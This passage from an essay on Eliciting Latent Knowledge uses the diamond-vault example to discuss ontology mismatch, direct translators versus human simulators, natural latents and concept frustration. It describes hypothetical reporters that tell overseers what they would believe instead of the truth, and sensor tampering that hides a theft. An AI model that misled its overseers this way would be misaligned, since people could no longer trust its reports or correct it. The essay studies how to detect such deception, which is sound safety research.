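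An AI may also represent things for which people have no concept. For example, a thief could corrupt the vault's computer memory through a property of transistors that nobody has discovered. A direct translator couldn't explain the method in human terms, but it could still report that the diamond was gone. That is good reason to think a finer ontology is manageable when the harm has consequences people understand. Reporting the outcome helps less when the harm is a slow change in people's own judgement. Christiano and colleagues accept that their version of ELK wouldn't detect such subtle manipulation, because the people affected would see only events that looked random.

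When an AI's concepts are coarser than ours, the reporter's best answer is often that the AI can't tell. Ordinary training gives the reporter little reason to learn to answer this way, because people label only situations in which they are confident of the answer. The truth probes that confidently classified statements about invented cities had a similar problem.

A cross-cutting ontology can still contain the answer if the AI combines several distinctions. Suppose one neuron represents whether the image is accurate and another represents whether it shows the diamond. The diamond is there if both are true or both are false, because if an image of an empty pedestal is inaccurate, the pedestal isn't empty. No single neuron represents whether the diamond is present, and a linear probe on these two would fail for the same reason that a linear reader fails on the monkeys' two tasks with circles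 and squares. A researcher might conclude that the AI can't tell whether the diamond is there, even though a reporter could find out just by checking whether the two values match.

### Whether a capable predictor must know about the theft

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about tampering, because it still predicts the image correctly after the camera stops showing the real room. It could hardly do this without working out what had happened to the camera.

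The argument is convincing about the camera but less so about the diamond. Suppose a thief puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. Once the predictor has computed that the screen will be there, it can predict the image without computing whether the thief takes the diamond. A network with limited computing power may well skip that step. Christiano and colleagues use a similar case against one of their own proposals, which rewards reporters for answering early in the predictor's calculation. If the thief rigs the camera first, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft will happen.

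A predictor that skipped the step could not answer "Is the diamond there?" while the screen was up. But it could answer "Does the video show what is really happening?", and Christiano and colleagues point out that a "no" would be enough for people to reject the plan. Asking about the sensors may therefore be safer than asking about the diamond, since the predictor has to model the sensors to make its predictions.

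The predictor has to represent more about the world if it has to predict further ahead. For example, if the screen will rip an hour later and expose the pedestal, the predictor has to represent whether the diamond is still there. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt about the extreme case, in which an agent acts optimally under every change in its environment. Such an agent must have learned the environment's true causal structure. No real network meets that condition, so the theorem gives a reason to expect more capable systems to represent more of the distinctions that matter to their tasks, but it can't establish that a particular network represents a given distinction.

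Current language models often have knowledge that they don't express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and that probes can find information about truth without labelled examples. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. The probes that separated truth from popular belief are further evidence that models have knowledge this method could use. But if an AI has merged "present" with "shown", its answer for an ideal evaluator would still be wrong on the ten nights of tampering.

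Even a predictor that represents the diamond's location may do so in a form that people don't recognise. Christiano and colleagues are less worried about an AI that models the world in terms of atoms than about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's categories aren't tidy abstractions at a higher or lower level than ours. They point out that researchers recognise some of the structure inside large language models but not much of the rest. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to ELK, also lists arbitrarily severe mismatches among the problem's difficulties.

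A severe mismatch between the AI's concepts and human ones makes honest translation more complex. Penalising complicated reporters may then fail to favour the direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to include a model of how people reason, but that model has a fixed size, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes a million numbers to specify, and the translator needs one number for every hundred variables in the predictor. The simulator is simpler once the predictor has more than 100 million variables.

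Christiano and colleagues found penalties on computing time more promising, since the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Training could still favor the simulator, though, if the human reasoning in the training examples is easy to imitate. Later proposals based the training objective partly on extra tasks in which someone has to predict human answers, which could expose a simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* replies that a scrambled simulator could answer the questions as before without helping with the extra tasks.

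### Reporters that can make any answer true

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently flexible reporter can fit almost any set of answers. In the vault, an AI that distinguishes all four states allows 2⁴ = 16 possible reporters, because each state can get a "yes" or a "no". If people label only the nights when the image is accurate, four of these reporters fit the labels perfectly.

| Reporter | Present but not shown | Absent but shown |
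|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No |
| Human simulator | No | Yes |
| "Yes" whenever the image misleads | Yes | Yes |
| "No" whenever the image misleads | No | No |

With n states, k of which have labels, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ reporters remain. More labels help, but people can provide them only for states they understand.

Logic provides a general version of this objection. A sentence is true only under an interpretation, which pairs its words with things and relations. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. So a reporter rewarded only for making people's labels come out true might pair "diamond" with the part of the predictor that represents eggs. It could then report accurately, by its own dictionary, what the predictor represents and still mislead everyone. The unrestricted alignments that could match almost any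 algorithm to a network rely on the same freedom to choose pairings.

One remedy is to require the interpretation to match how the predictor uses its own activity. If some pattern really means that the diamond is there, changing it to the pattern for "absent" should lower the predicted reading on the scale but leave the predicted image the same if a screen covers the lens. A reporter that had paired "diamond" with eggs would probably fail this test. Another suggestion is to train the reporter on interpretability researchers' explanations of parts of the network, and to follow how each part develops during training. This would reward the reporter for using the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn the researchers' systematic mistakes.

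Christiano and colleagues hope that people would recognise the right interpretation when they saw it. They imagine aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. Working out the universe's rules from inside it might take tens of thousands of years, but if we had the program, matching its parts to everyday things might take only a few years. This hope doesn't satisfy them, because they want a procedure for recognising a correct match in any model.

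### Concepts that are guaranteed to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts determine its own. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the connection between them with different concepts. Alice's concept is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: once we know the concept's value, X₁ provides no further information about X₂;
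- redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the concept's value, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either part. Once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about how the molecules move in one part by studying exactly how they move in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of any concept Bob could use to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Bob's concept must capture everything the two observations have in common. That includes Alice's concept, because its value can be worked out from either observation, so Bob's concept determines it. The converse also holds for concepts that satisfy mediation. Bob could use X₁ itself as his concept, because X₁ can't add any information about X₂ once he already knows X₁. If Alice's concept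 is a function of whatever concept Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

In the vault example, let X₁ be the camera image and X₂ the reading on the scale. If the camera never failed and nobody left a copy of the diamond, "the diamond is there" would be a natural latent. Any AI whose concepts fully explained why the two observations agree would then have the information needed to tell whether the diamond is there. Its concepts could be finer than ours, but they could not merge "present" with "absent".

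The image isn't always reliable on the 1,000 nights in the table, so redundancy holds only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by the entropy, or average uncertainty, that remains. There are 0.40 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, and 0.15 bits remain for someone who has seen the image. An AI that used the image as its only concept would also fall short by 0.15 bits.

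Because entropy is an average, rare disasters hardly affect it. If tampering succeeded on one night in a million and the camera were otherwise perfect, the remaining uncertainty would be only about 0.00002 bits. The approximate theorem would then give an almost perfect guarantee, though the AI could still merge the one night of theft with the safe ones. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the cases ELK is about.

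The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it or how complicated it is. It assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the observations, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts converge widely in practice. One reason they give is that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must already have narrowed down what it could refer to. This is some reason for optimism about everyday objects like diamonds, but less about an AI's concepts for things people have never noticed.

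### Signs that a human concept is missing

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, try to detect when an AI relies on a concept that its users lack. They imagine someone who believes the earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles, expecting one distance to increase as the other decreases. A traveller who goes below the surface can get closer to both poles, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

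They compare two human concepts, 1 and 2, with a direction j that a sparse autoencoder has found in a network. If Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two human concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to the new direction, the three are frustrated when

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ × S₂ⱼ).

In the vault, "the image shows the diamond" and "the diamond is there" usually go together, so Z₁₂ should be positive. Successful tampering is positively associated with the first and negatively with the second, so the product should be negative. An analyst who had never thought of tampering could in principle notice the mismatch and investigate the direction.

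Parisini and colleagues don't use ordinary cosine similarity, because two directions can be close together for reasons unrelated to the task. They replace the usual inner product of q and d with qᵀFd, where F is the average of

p(1 − p)ggᵀ

over inputs near the boundary between two answers. Here p is the probability that a network gives to one of the answers, and g records how sensitive the network's score for that answer is to each activation. Differences that hardly affect the answer therefore count for little.

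In 50 simulations of a round earth and 50 of a flat one, with depth as the hidden concept, the new measure showed more frustration on the round earth (p = 0.0054), while the ordinary measure showed no significant difference (p = 0.118). In further simulations, a hidden concept that caused frustration lowered the accuracy of networks that had to base their answers on the known human concepts. Networks without that restriction were no less accurate with such a concept than with one that reinforced the known concepts.

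They also tested real data. In 28,000 news headlines, positive and negative sentiment were inversely related, but both increased with the intensity of the sentiment. Adding intensity as a concept in a network that detected sarcasm reduced the frustration between positive and negative sentiment. The same happened between colour and shape when they added wing pattern to a network that used those two concepts to distinguish gulls from terns. The evidence is weak, because p was 0.0488 in both cases and came from ten rounds of training on largely the same data.

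Frustration also doesn't prove that a concept is missing. Three quantities can each have a correlation of −0.3 with the other two, which meets the definition of frustration without any inconsistency, although Parisini and colleagues call frustration a contradiction. The method is more useful for suggesting where to look. It can find tampering only if the AI represents tampering separately, so it would miss a case where the AI has merged the concepts of a safe diamond and a convincing picture of one.

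### Extending answers from easy cases to hard ones

Some researchers responded to the ELK report by asking whether any algorithm could solve ontology identification automatically. They required a guarantee that a reporter trained on a limited set of easy cases would never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and would correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside that set.

Together, these guarantees may be very powerful. If the reporter's new "yes" is certain to be correct, we can add that case to the training examples and repeat the process. As long as we can keep finding predictors that compute something useful about the remaining cases, we can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly. The researchers found this implausible and suspected that no algorithm could provide these guarantees, though they didn't prove it.

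They thought the algorithm would need to know what people value. For example, a diamond that someone has turned into its exact mirror image is still a diamond for most purposes. A dog changed in the same way would look healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't use any food on earth. Labels from ordinary cases don't show that this change matters for "Is the dog healthy?" but not for "Is the diamond there?"

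Critics replied that repeating the process can't produce information that wasn't already in the examples and the predictor. Small errors would also accumulate. If each round independently had a 99.9% chance of adding only correct answers, 1,000 rounds would all succeed only about 37% of the time. Others thought the reporter could decline to answer unclear cases. That would be enough for a system that only needs to find a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe, and it seems a reasonable answer to the mirror-image problem if the reporter can recognise which cases are unclear.

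The argument also assumes that a simple reporter can extract correct new answers from what the predictor computes. Conflation can make that assumption false. The diamond is gone on some nights when the image is classed as "shown" and on some when it is classed as "not shown". If the AI distinguishes only these two cases, a reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" every night, even though the diamond is safe on 920 nights out of 1,000.
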